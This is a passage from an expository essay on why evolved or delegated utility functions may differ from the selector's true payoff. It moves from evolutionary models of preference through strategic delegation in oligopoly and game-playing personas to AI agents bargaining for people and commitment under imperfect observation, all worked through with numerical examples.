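Rayo and Robson's last application is imitation. Suppose a second individual sees what the first one did, but not why. The first individual's action reflects both nature's signal and its own, so the second can learn from it. In the numerical example, if the second individual's own signal is 16, the best action given all three signals is 12. Nature can achieve this by penalising distance from the first individual's choice of 11, so that the second puts a weight of 4/5 on that choice and 1/5 on its own signal.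 If nature's precision were 1 instead of 3, the weight on the first individual's choice would fall to 2/3. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes or flowers. The monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but are much harder to teach to fear flowers.

### Wanting things because of what else is on the table

In Rayo and Robson's model, the individual lacks one of the signals but interprets its own correctly. Samuelson and Swinkels instead assume an individual that sees signals about both of its options but interprets them all, including the noise in them, by one fixed rule.

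The individual can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Each choice gives it some chance of success, which means surviving to reproduce. Success is worth 1, and nature can also attach a bonus to accepting. The best bonus is zero only if the two choices are equally good, on average, whenever the individual thinks they are. Nature should add a bonus if accepting is actually better in those cases, and a penalty if it is worse.

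In one example, rejecting succeeds one time in three, but the individual's impression of that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that accepting succeeds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the individual sees it exactly. With no bonus, the individual succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best bonus, 1/3, raises this to 52.5 per cent. Someone who knew both chances would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. The bonus therefore recovers only part of the loss, whereas Rayo and Robson's added term recovers all of it.

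The size of the bonus depends on the mistakes the individual makes when nearly indifferent, because a small bonus changes only those decisions. Samuelson and Swinkels describe an individual who overrates an option on average but underrates it when the choice is close. Nature should therefore push the individual further towards the option, despite the average overrating.

An individual can also make different mistakes about the same good in different settings. Suppose that going without steak gives a 50 per cent chance of success, but the individual's impression of that chance is again pure noise. The individual correctly judges the chance of success from getting and eating steak, which lies between 3/8 and 3/4 when the steak is already on a plate and between 1/8 and 1 when the individual has to hunt for it. The average is 9/16 in both cases, but the wider range makes the individual's judgement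 more useful for hunting, since a hunt that looks bad may be very bad. The best bonus is therefore 3/8 for the steak on the plate and only 1/8 for the hunt.

If steak can have only one utility, nature cannot get both the hunting and eating decisions right. With a bonus of 3/8 in both, the least promising hunts the individual would accept would succeed 37.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than staying at home. With a bonus of 1/8 in both, the individual would turn down steaks that were worth eating. Nature can solve this by giving steak a utility of 1/8 and making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten, which lowers utility by 1/4. The difference in utility between eating and refusing a visible steak is then 3/8, while the difference between hunting and staying at home is still 1/8.

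The individual's utility now depends on an option it didn't choose, which economists usually regard as irrational. It would be happier if nobody had shown it the steak. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people put the cashews away before dinner, and why a dieter who is certain to resist rich food may still avoid being near it. A preference for immediate rewards can't easily explain the dieter's behavior, because the dieter expects to make the same choice whether or not the food is nearby.

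They expect temptation to be common because people usually know more about how to get things than about what those things are worth to them. But in one of their examples, nature leaves the decision alone where the individual's information is worse and interferes where it is better.

A related argument explains why some fears resist reassurance. A swamp with poisonous snakes might kill one visitor in 1,000 and give the rest no warning, while a poisonous mushroom might kill two eaters in 1,000 and make the others sick. The mushroom is deadlier, but someone who misjudges it will probably find out and stop eating it, whereas someone who misjudges the swamp will keep crossing it until a snake bites. Natural selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes more strongly than a fear of mushrooms, and favour one that reassurance doesn't remove.

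### When no utility function will do

Nature can't always find a U that makes up for what the individual doesn't know. Rayo and Robson call the general question "delicate" when states and signals vary continuously, and their theorem avoids it by adding the conditions listed above. The question is easier when there are finitely many states and equally many signals. The individual's probabilities for each state after each possible t then form a square table, which is almost always invertible. If it is, exactly one function of the action, the state and s reproduces the expected fitness of a fully informed individual. With fewer signals than states, there are usually many such functions. With more, there may be none, because there are more equations than unknowns.

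For example, an animal might come across a bush with either red or blue berries. One colour is poisonous, and selection has had time to respond to which one it is. The animal doesn't know, so it puts the chance of poison at one half whichever colour it sees. If U depends only on whether the animal eats, how many offspring it has, and s, then its expected utility from eating is the same for both colours, so it will eat both or neither. The theorem doesn't apply, because seeing red instead of blue doesn't change the animal's beliefs.

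The remedy is to let U depend on colour, so that red berries taste foul. This is a small step from case IV towards case III, and real animals seem to have taken many such steps. The theorem covers animals that lack a fact but otherwise interpret their surroundings correctly, not animals that don't know what their surroundings mean.

### Why nature does not simply inform the individual

An individual who knew s would need no special tastes, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes evolve much more easily than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection will favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reason. To build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body, selection would have to search by trial and error through a vastly larger set of possible brains. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that basic grammar,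 which people seem to inherit in some form, would fill a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. Individuals can't work out nutrition for themselves either, because nobody has enough children to learn which nutrients lead to healthy births.

The claim that utility functions exist to carry knowledge depends on this argument, which is plausible but rests on a judgement about what is hard to evolve rather than a calculation. Rayo and Robson prove that the right tastes can replace the missing knowledge, but not that nature had to use them. They accept that informing the individual would have led to the same choices, and say that evolution's method may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance".

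The method also requires the individual not to learn too much from its own tastes. In the numerical example, an individual who noticed that it disliked straying from 10 could infer that nature's signal was 10 and correctly estimate the state at 11. But it would still have the taste, so it would maximise −(x − 11)² − 3(x − 10)² and choose 10.25, counting nature's signal twice. Its expected fitness would fall from −0.25 to −0.81. Samuelson and Swinkels rule this out by assumption, since they think it unlikely that our ancestors reasoned about what their feelings implied. People today can reason this way, and Samuelson and Swinkels recommend it. They suggest that a pregnant woman who craves a food should take the craving as some evidence that it is good for her.

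The same double counting occurs if the individual learns s from a book. A utility function that was ideal for an ignorant actor becomes a handicap once the actor has the selector's information, and the best U is V again. A selector who expects the actor to learn later must therefore choose between a U that suits the actor now and one that will suit it afterwards, a choice that never arose when nature was the selector.

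### Is this how it happened?

Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* challenges Robson's account as history. Vromen doubts that our ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit, and sees no evidence that they competed with automata. Robson's rule for the bandit problem is to alternate between the arms, keep a running total of the difference in utility, and settle on the arm that is ahead once the difference is large enough. Vromen points out that this takes a good memory, although Robson holds that utility evolved before much intelligence did. An animal without that memory might stay with an arm that had just satisfied it and otherwise switch, and it could go on switching forever. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why intelligence is useful to a creature that already has a utility function.

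Vromen also calls it arbitrary to assume that a hard-wired animal would need a separate setting for each pair of meals, and notes that comparing utilities takes effort every time. Many evolutionary psychologists favour a third possibility, in which people have specialised mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats, each mixing wants and beliefs. These objections weaken the case that selection produced a general-purpose maximiser. They do less to weaken the idea that inherited wants make up for missing knowledge, since a specialised mechanism could do that too.

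Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept Samuelson and Swinkels's main idea that utility fills the gap between what an action is worth and what the individual thinks it is worth, which they call Gap Theory. They reject a second claim they find in the same literature, that how much creatures enjoy an action is unrelated to how much it contributes to fitness. They simulated a population whose members chose between two actions and passed on their utilities with small mutations. The utility and fitness of one action became positively correlated when the agents underestimated it and negatively correlated when they overestimated it. Both correlations were statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.012 in magnitude.

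Korb and Brumley also suggest that feelings evolved before prediction did. Early animals with no foresight would have needed to enjoy what was good for them, and later ones would have inherited the connection. In their simulations, a positive correlation always appeared when utility evolved first, and it persisted after prediction began to evolve. This contradicts Samuelson and Swinkels less than Korb and Brumley imply. Samuelson and Swinkels also say that an action with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and that strong urges to flee dangerous animals are therefore unsurprising.

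### Fitness and utility as different quantities

Philosophers have questioned whether fitness and utility are similar enough to compare. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, argues that natural selection and rational choice lead to the same outcomes only under three conditions. Fitness and utility must rank the options in the same order. The problem must involve only one utility function, or amounts of utility must be meaningfully comparable across different functions. And a search that proceeds by small improvements must arrive at the best option overall.

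Schulz illustrates the second condition with two ways of making life easier. Prairie dogs that can't tolerate extreme temperatures can dig tunnels, and biologists can say whether the tunnels increase the number of offspring. A person who can't get what they want can learn to want something else. Economists using standard theory can't say whether this makes the person better off, because the theory has no common scale for utility before and after the change. The number of offspring means the same thing in every case, whereas utility may stand for pleasure in one case and moral commitment in another.

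Rayo and Robson's model satisfies this condition because nature compares utility functions by the offspring they lead to, not by how much utility they provide. The model fails the first condition by design. Given only t, the individual in the example would expect more offspring from 14 than from 11, yet it prefers 11. The actor makes the choices the selector favors because the actor's utility doesn't rank the options by the fitness the actor expects.

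The third condition is a more serious difficulty. Selection improves an existing U gradually, so it can get stuck at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best. Rayo and Robson do not model this process. Samuelson and Swinkels assume conditions under which fitness has a single peak as the utilities vary, so that small changes, such as liking steak slightly more, eventually lead to the best U. That is reasonable for one or two tastes at a time but harder to defend for a whole utility function with many interacting parts. Schulz adds that in a cultural species, a preference for what is popular can spread even if it reduces fitness.

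### From what utility contains to how the brain represents it

The 2025 survey by Robson and Robalino keeps the basic explanation. Its main example is an animal that divides its time among several foods, each found in several places. If the chances of finding each food stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix where the animal looks and for how long. If they change too quickly, selection can instead make the function that turns a diet into offspring the animal's utility function, and leave the animal to find the best diet it can.

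Much of the survey concerns the brain. Robson and Robalino argue that utility is "substantive", meaning that it exists as measurable neural activity that drives choice. They rely on an experiment in which researchers offered two monkeys gambles over amounts of juice and worked out each monkey's utility function from its choices. The researchers then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded the neurons that release dopamine. The firing rates rose with the amount of juice in much the same way as the utilities did. Scientists still disagree about whether dopamine mainly serves learning or wanting. Robson and Robalino are more tentative about the further idea that utility is felt pleasure.

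The experiment supports the view that animals have something like a utility function in their heads, but it doesn't show where the function came from, since a monkey could have learned the value of juice during its own life. The survey also argues that, because neurons are noisy, utility should shift to suit the range of outcomes the animal has recently met. Such a function depends partly on what the actor has seen, which Rayo and Robson's theorem excludes.

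## The case for a different utility function when rivals respond to it

The actors described so far have mostly faced nature, which doesn't react to what they want. A berry is equally poisonous whether or not an animal likes it. But rivals do react, so if a firm's competitors know that its manager cares more about sales than profit, they will plan for that, and the owner may gain from how they change their plans. Economists call it strategic delegation when a selector chooses a utility function other than V for this reason.

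The proof that U should equal V doesn't cover this case, because the selector's payoff is now V(a, r), where a is the actor's choice and r is the rival's. For any given r, an actor with utility function V still makes the best choice for the selector. But a rival who knows U chooses r partly in response to it, so a different U may lead to an r that is better for the selector, and that gain may exceed the loss from the actor's poorer choice of a.

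### Agents who make threats believable

Thomas Schelling set out the general idea in 1960. In a game of pure conflict, a player wants to hide its plans. But when opponents share some interests, such as avoiding a war, as most real opponents do, a player can gain by committing to a plan and letting the other side know. One way to commit is to hand the decision to somebody else. For example, a firm that passes debts it is owed to a collection agency no longer hears the debtors' pleas.

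Schelling's harshest example is a gang that sends sadists to collect extortion money. A gang that wants only money has little to gain from hurting a victim who has already refused to pay, so the victim may not believe the threat. The victim will believe a collector who enjoys violence, and will pay. The gang therefore makes more money by sending collectors whose preferences differ from its own. The same reasoning applies to Vickers's monopolist, who hires a combative manager to keep an entrant out.

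### Two firms and their managers

These examples have only one selector. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what happens when the owners of competing firms all choose their managers' incentives. In their model, each owner wants profit and rewards a manager for α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue. The managers learn both reward schemes and then choose their outputs simultaneously.

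Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 40 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Profit is revenue minus cost, so the manager's reward equals revenue minus α × cost. The manager therefore behaves like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is 10α. Call this perceived cost k. The first manager picks the output q₁ that maximises (40 − q₁ − q₂ − k₁)q₁, which gives

q₁ = (40 − q₂ − k₁)/2.

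The manager cuts output by half a unit for every extra unit it expects from the rival. Solving this equation together with the rival's gives

q₁ = (40 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3 and price = (40 + k₁ + k₂)/3.

If both owners keep U = profit, both perceived costs are 10. Each firm produces 10 units, the price is 20, and each owner earns 100.

If only the first owner rewards sales, its profit is (20 + k₁)(50 − 2k₁)/9, which is highest at k₁ = 2.5, or α = 1/4. Its manager then produces 15 units, and the rival cuts its output to 7.5. The price falls to 17.5, but the first owner earns 112.5 and the rival 56.25.

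The first owner gains only because the rival produces less. If the rival had kept producing 10 units, the price would have been 15 and the first owner would have earned 75. A small departure from profit maximization has almost no direct effect on the owner's profit, because profit hardly changes near its peak. But the rival's cut in output raises the price of every unit the first firm sells, so some departure is worthwhile.

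The second owner can do the same. If the rival's manager has perceived cost k₂, the first owner does best by choosing k₁ = 5 − k₂/4. When both owners follow this rule, both perceived costs are 4.

| Perceived costs | Outputs | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 100 and 100 |
| 2.5 and 10 | 15 and 7.5 | 17.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| 4 and 4 | 12 and 12 | 16 | 72 and 72 |
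| 10 and 4 | 8 and 14 | 18 | 64 and 112 |

Both owners now earn less than if they had both told their managers to maximise profit. But an owner who goes back to U = profit while the rival's perceived cost stays at 4 earns even less, 64 instead of 72. Only the customers gain, since they get more of the product at a lower price.

Departing from V is worthwhile only when there are rivals, but not too many. A monopolist wants its manager to maximise profit, and Fershtman and Judd prove that owners come close to wanting the same as the number of firms grows. With the numbers above, the best perceived cost is 4 in an industry of two or three firms, 7.3 with ten firms and 9.7 with a hundred.

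### Known, and impossible to revise in secret

The result requires that U be common knowledge among the managers, meaning that each knows both utility functions, knows that the other knows them, and so on. It also requires that an owner can't secretly change U afterwards. Once the rival has settled on 7.5 units, the first owner would prefer its manager to produce 11.25 units instead of 15, which would raise its profit from 112.5 to about 126.6. An owner who could secretly tell the manager to maximise profit would therefore do so. A rival who expected this would not cut its output, and both firms would again produce 10 units.

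Fershtman and Judd think both conditions are reasonable for managers. Managers' contracts last a long time and seldom change, so competitors would eventually learn each other's incentives, and each owner wants its own manager's incentives to be known. Fershtman and Judd assume that rivals know these incentives and don't model how they learn them.

The selector and the actor don't need to have the same information about the state of the world. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners know only the probabilities of different levels of demand and cost when they write the contracts, and the managers see the actual levels before choosing output.

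Certainty about outcomes weakens the argument because each owner can simply order its manager to produce exactly 10 units, which amounts to giving the manager an automaton's U. A manager under such an order won't cut output in response to a rival, so the other owner gains nothing by making its own manager aggressive, and its best reply is to order 10 units as well. Both owners earning 100 is then an equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both earning 72 is also an equilibrium, but Fershtman and Judd expect owners to settle on the one that is better for both.

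When demand is uncertain, a fixed order is unattractive because it prevents the manager from responding to the demand they observe. Fershtman and Judd therefore think their result needs uncertainty to be convincing. Strategic delegation is possible under complete information, but it explains real contracts better when owners know less than their managers.

Uncertainty can also limit how far owners depart from profit. Suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 5 or 15, independently of the other's, and both managers learn both costs. The owners must choose a single α before they know the costs. Fershtman and Judd's formula then gives a best weight on profit of about 0.58, compared with 0.4 when the cost is always 10.

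### Why the sign reverses when firms set prices

If firms set prices instead of quantities, an aggressive manager harms its owner. A rival that expects the manager to produce more cuts its own output, but a rival that expects the manager to charge less usually cuts its own price too. An owner whose firm sets prices therefore wants a manager who is known to be reluctant to cut them.

Suppose the two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each firm's sales are 43 − 2 × its own price + the rival's price. Unit cost is still 10. If both managers maximise profit, each firm charges 21, sells 22 units and earns 242. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, the manager's reward puts a weight of 1.15 on profit and −0.15 on revenue, so the manager acts as if unit cost were 11.5. Each firm then charges 22, sells 21 units and earns 252. Customers pay more, but less than the 26.50 the owners would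 charge if they could fix prices together.

This time the owners are better off than if both had kept U = V. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) also found that when owners choose incentives strategically, firms that set quantities behave more like perfectly competitive firms, while firms that set prices behave more like colluding ones.

The reversal makes strategic delegation hard to use as practical advice, because the selector has to know both that rivals will respond and in which direction. Rewarding sales helps an owner when competitors give way, but loses the owner money when they match the firm's price cuts. Setting U equal to V gives up a possible gain in either kind of market, but the selector doesn't need to know which kind it is in.

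### Wanting what the other player wants

*The Ecology of Preference*, a dissertation on evolutionary game theory, extends the argument beyond firms. According to its abstract, it is a fallacy that the best agents mirror their principals when those agents face other players. People often make the corresponding assumption about evolution, that selection favours actors who value outcomes in proportion to the fitness those outcomes bring. The preferences that emerge in the dissertation's model are "manipulative", meaning that they force opponents into favourable actions. They also raise the population's average fitness. Profits likewise rise in the price-setting example, but not in the quantity-setting one.

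Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues apply the idea to individuals in *Strategic Choice of Preferences*. In their model, each person first adopts a "persona", such as a mood or a habit of generosity, and then plays a game as that persona would, so the selector and the actor are the same person at different times. Over a lifetime, people learn which personas serve their underlying interests, and in any particular game they act on the persona they have. They assume that a persona is binding and that other players can see it, and argue that both assumptions are often roughly true of people, since emotions are slow to change and hard to fake.

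In one of their games, a player does best by caring only about the other player. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Down | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

A selfish column player always prefers Right, so the row player chooses Up and each gets 1. A column player that cares only about the row player's payoff will choose Left, and a row player that knows this can safely choose Down. The row player then gets 3 and the column player gets 2, twice what it would get if it were selfish. This works only if the column player can't become selfish again, because a selfish player that expected Down would choose Right and get 3.

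### Charity in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Wolpert and colleagues' example, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each player can be selfish or "charitable", which means giving equal weight to both players' payoffs.

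A charitable player cooperates if its partner does, because the average payoff is then 5, compared with 3 if it defects. Against a selfish player, it expects defection and defects too, because the average is then 4, compared with 3 if it cooperates. A charitable player therefore does as well against a selfish opponent as a selfish player would. Two charitable players can get 5 each, compared with 4 each for two selfish players.

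The example doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two charitable players who each expect the other to defect will both defect, since 4 is more than 3. A player facing a selfish opponent gets 4 whether it is selfish or charitable, so it has no reason to become charitable. Wolpert and colleagues select the equilibrium in which both players are charitable and cooperate because it is the efficient one, but the players would have to coordinate on it.

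The model also predicts that punishing defection can sometimes destroy cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 20, mutual defection gives each 16, and a lone defector gets 30 while the other player gets nothing. Charitable players can then cooperate without being exploited by selfish ones, because a charitable player facing a defector also defects, preferring 16 to an average of 15. Now suppose each defector is fined 5, so mutual defection gives each player 11 and a lone defector gets 25. A charitable player facing a defector now cooperates, since an average of 12.5 is better than 11. A selfish player can exploit this to get 25 instead of 20, so both players choose to be selfish, both defect, and each gets 11.

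Psychologists and economists have observed that material incentives can "crowd out" good behaviour, and they usually explain this by distinguishing between kinds of moral motive. The explanation here assumes only that the persona is chosen out of self-interest. It applies to a limited range of payoffs, though, and a fine large enough to make defection unprofitable would still deter it.

Wolpert and colleagues also find that cooperation is most fragile when the gain from it is largest. They define two safety margins: how strongly a charitable player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, and how strongly it prefers to defect against a defector. For given payoffs from mutual cooperation and lone defection, these margins and the gain from cooperating add up to a fixed number, so a larger gain leaves less margin for mistakes. In the first example, the margins are 2 and 1, and the gain is 1.

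### Acting at random in the Traveler's Dilemma

An airline has destroyed identical antiques belonging to two travellers. Each traveller separately claims a value from 2 to 101. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds 2 for the traveller who made it and subtracts 2 for the other. A traveller always gains by undercutting the other by 1, so two rational travellers who each expect the other to be rational will both claim 2. In experiments, people usually claim amounts close to the maximum.

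Wolpert and colleagues let each traveller choose between being rational and picking a claim at random. The table gives the average payoffs.

| | Other is random | Other is rational |
|---|---|---|
| You are random | 34.8 | 53.3 |
| You are rational | 49.6 | 2 |

If one traveller is known to be random, the rational reply is to claim 97 or 98, and both do well, the random traveller even better than the rational one. The model has three equilibria: one traveller is random and the other rational, the reverse, or each is random with a probability of about 0.78. Averaged together, the equilibria favour high claims. If the bonus and penalty rise above about 38, both travellers choose to be rational. Experiments likewise find lower claims when these amounts are larger.

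The match with the experiments is loose. Wolpert and colleagues chose the two personas themselves and averaged over several equilibria, and they describe the comparison as informal. A traveller who picks at random is also as likely to claim 10 as 100, but people don't seem to play that way.

Wolpert and colleagues prove that if every player can adopt a persona of total indifference, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. Indifferent players are willing both to go along with the chosen outcome and to punish anyone who adopts a different persona. Fershtman and Judd restrict owners to rewards based on a firm's own profit and sales, partly because such models may have no equilibrium when any contract is possible. Departing from V can therefore help when U is common knowledge, but the model's predictions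 depend on which functions the selector can install.

### Machines that bargain for people

People have difficulty adopting new wants and proving that they have done so, but a programmer may be able to do both for a machine. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argued in 2019 that AI designers have to specify their systems' preferences and need a theory of how to do it well.

Such a theory has trouble when a game has several equilibria, because a designer can't say which U is best without predicting how the machines will play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that help without requiring this prediction. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change "safe" if no party can end up worse off than it would have been by default, however the machines would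 have played.

In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. A country can send its army or only its leader, and whichever it sends can demand the land or give way. A country is always better off sending its army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. By default, both countries therefore send their armies, and they go to war if both demand the desert.

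The two countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives act on without armies | What the countries really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, one gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
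| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

To the representatives, the new game has the same structure as the old one, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will play it the same way. Where they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute. If they would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how often the representatives would demand the desert, because the change can't leave either country worse off, whatever the representatives do.

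In the duopoly, the first owner chooses a U different from V to change its rival's behavior. The two countries instead do so to make the worst outcome of their bargaining harmless, while the bargaining itself goes on exactly as before.

The conditions are demanding. Each country must be able to see the other's instructions, and each instruction must apply only if the other country gives a matching one, since a country that disarmed alone could be invaded. The representatives must also treat the harmless dispute as they would a war. A human commissioner would know that nobody was going to die and might demand the desert more often, whereas a machine with the right U would not. In some games, one player can make a safe improvement by changing only its own representative's utilities and options. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe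 improvement is NP-complete, and no fast general method is known for such problems.

Later researchers achieve similar results without changing what the representative wants. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), computer programs act for the players and renegotiate a better outcome when their default choices would lead to a wasteful one. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players choose symbolic moves, or tokens. The players first promise which real actions they will take and which payments they will make for each combination of tokens, and then choose their tokens.

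In one proposed scheme, the players sell a security to an outsider before the game and keep the money. In a version of Chicken, two daring players get −9 each, and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. The players promise that if both tokens say "dare", they will play a better outcome instead and give the surplus of 24 to the security's holder. Each player is still left with −9, so neither has a new reason to dare. If each player dares one time in six, the security is worth 2/3.

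Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Tokens combined with payments between the players were available much more often than changes to the representatives' utilities, and brought larger gains. But when a game has several safe improvements, the players may disagree about which to adopt. Changing utilities tended to lead to disagreements that were easier to resolve than those from the other methods.

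### Perfect control and a poor outcome

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, ask how well a group of principals does when each has its own machine agent. They separate control (whether each agent serves its own principal) from cooperation (whether the agents work well together). Either can fail because aims differ or because the agents lack ability.

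They measure alignment between a principal and its agent by putting both utility functions on a common scale and measuring the distance between them. Alignment is 1 when their preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. An agent's capability is the share of the available range of utility that it achieves, given what the others do. For example, if an agent's best reply would earn 10 and its worst would earn 0, earning 8 gives it a capability of 0.8.

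Two self-driving cars can score perfectly on both measures and still leave their passengers worse off on average than they could be. Each car can take the motorway, worth 6, or the beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. When each car has its passenger's utility function, neither car makes a mistake, but the passengers get 1 less on average than if the cars had split up. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games this loss can be arbitrarily large, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

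They don't study how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, but the duopoly shows that a selector needs more than their alignment measure to choose an agent. A manager with a perceived cost of 2.5 is less aligned with the owner than one who maximises profit, but earns the owner 112.5 instead of 100 against a profit-maximising rival who knows the manager's perceived cost.

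## Whether the strategic advantage survives when rivals cannot see the utility function

An owner whose manager has a perceived cost of 2.5 earns 112.5 because the rival knows about the manager and cuts its output to 7.5. If the rival can't see the manager's contract and assumes that it rewards profit, the rival produces 10 units. Expecting this, the manager produces (40 − 10 − 2.5)/2 = 13.75 units, which lowers the price to 16.25. The owner then earns about 86, less than the 100 it would have earned with a manager rewarded for profit, because its manager still overproduces but the rival doesn't cut its output in response.

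### Secret contracts

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that rivals can't see can still commit a manager. Katz found that, under certain conditions, it can't do so in a Nash equilibrium, where each party's plan is the best reply to the others' plans. A rival can't react to a contract it can't see, so each owner has to take the rival's output as given. For any given rival output, the owner does best with a manager who maximises profit, by the same proof used for U = V when nobody else responded. In equilibrium, each firm therefore makes its most profitable reply to the other, which happens only when both produce 10 units and both owners earn 100.

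An owner who delegates alone loses the advantage when the contract is secret. But the two owners together do better under secrecy, since they earn only 72 each when both contracts are public. When firms set prices, secrecy lowers the owners' profits from 252 each to 242.

Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and manager, such as idleness and the sharing of risk. It also requires owner and manager to have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. The owner will then include contract terms for other reasons, and these may commit the manager as a side effect. For example, suppose every owner in an industry rewards sales because profits are easy to falsify. A rival can then expect an aggressive manager without reading the contract. A selector who can install any U at no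 cost has no such motive to depart from V, so a rival who can't see U has more reason to expect V.

### A slightly unreliable view

Most contracts are only partly public. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that commitment can lose all its strategic advantage if rivals observe it even slightly imperfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

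| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns more from C whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they move at the same time, both play C and each get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move first, the leader does better by playing S, because the follower matches it and the leader gets 5.

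Now suppose the follower gets only a report of the leader's move, and the report is correct 99 per cent of the time. Consider equilibria in pure strategies, where neither player randomizes. If the leader's equilibrium plan is to play S, the follower knows this and will treat a report of C as an error, so it plays S whatever the report. But then the leader can switch to C without changing the follower's move, and get 6 instead of 5, so playing S can't be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both to play C, as they would if the follower had seen nothing.

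This argument works however accurate the report is, as long as any report could be the result of an error and the follower has a single best reply to each move. In the duopoly, a rival who expects an ordinary manager but receives a report of an aggressive one will attribute the report to error and keep producing 10 units. Neither owner then gains by choosing a different U, so each firm produces 10 units and each owner earns 100.

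### Equilibria that leave something to chance

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. They showed that when observation errors are rare, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation.

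With reports that are 99 per cent accurate, the leader in this equilibrium plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower plays S after a report of S. After a report of C, it plays S about 49 per cent of the time and C otherwise. It is willing to mix because a report of C is as likely to be wrong as right. The leader plays S and is misreported with probability 0.99 × 0.01, and plays C and is correctly reported with probability 0.01 × 0.99.

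The leader earns 4.99 on average, almost the full 5. With 90 per cent accuracy it would earn 4.88, and Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists until accuracy falls below 75 per cent. But the game also has the equilibrium in which both players choose C, and another in which the leader rarely plays S and earns about 4.01. In Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players settle on one equilibrium, they settle on the one that is best for the leader.

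Their equilibrium is an awkward account of how owners behave. The leader earns the same from S as from C, so it has no positive reason to play S exactly 99 per cent of the time. An owner would have to hire an aggressive manager nearly always and an ordinary one occasionally, and the rival would pay attention to reports only because of the occasional ordinary hires.

Accidents can have the same effect more naturally. Suppose that a leader who means to play one move makes the other by mistake 2 per cent of the time. If the leader is expected to play S, a report of C is about twice as likely to be right as wrong, since 0.02 × 0.99 is about twice 0.98 × 0.01. The follower should therefore act on the report, and the leader again gains by playing S. Owners rarely hire the wrong manager by accident, but their contracts do differ for reasons unrelated to rivals, so an unexpected report about a manager's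 incentives may well be true.

These replies extend to most games beyond Bagwell's example, but not all. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that for any number of leaders and followers, and almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the perfectly observed game survives small errors in observation. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* identifies a class of exceptions, in which the value of a commitment depends on prices that others choose from a continuous range.

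A small cost of observing the leader's move can also undermine commitment as much as observation errors do. A follower who is sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to commit. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in standard models of quantity-setting and price-setting firms, equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the leader's move were hidden. The value of commitment returns if players are prone to error, like the Boltzmann-rational actors described earlier. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) instead lets the follower choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

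### Threats that nobody has to carry out

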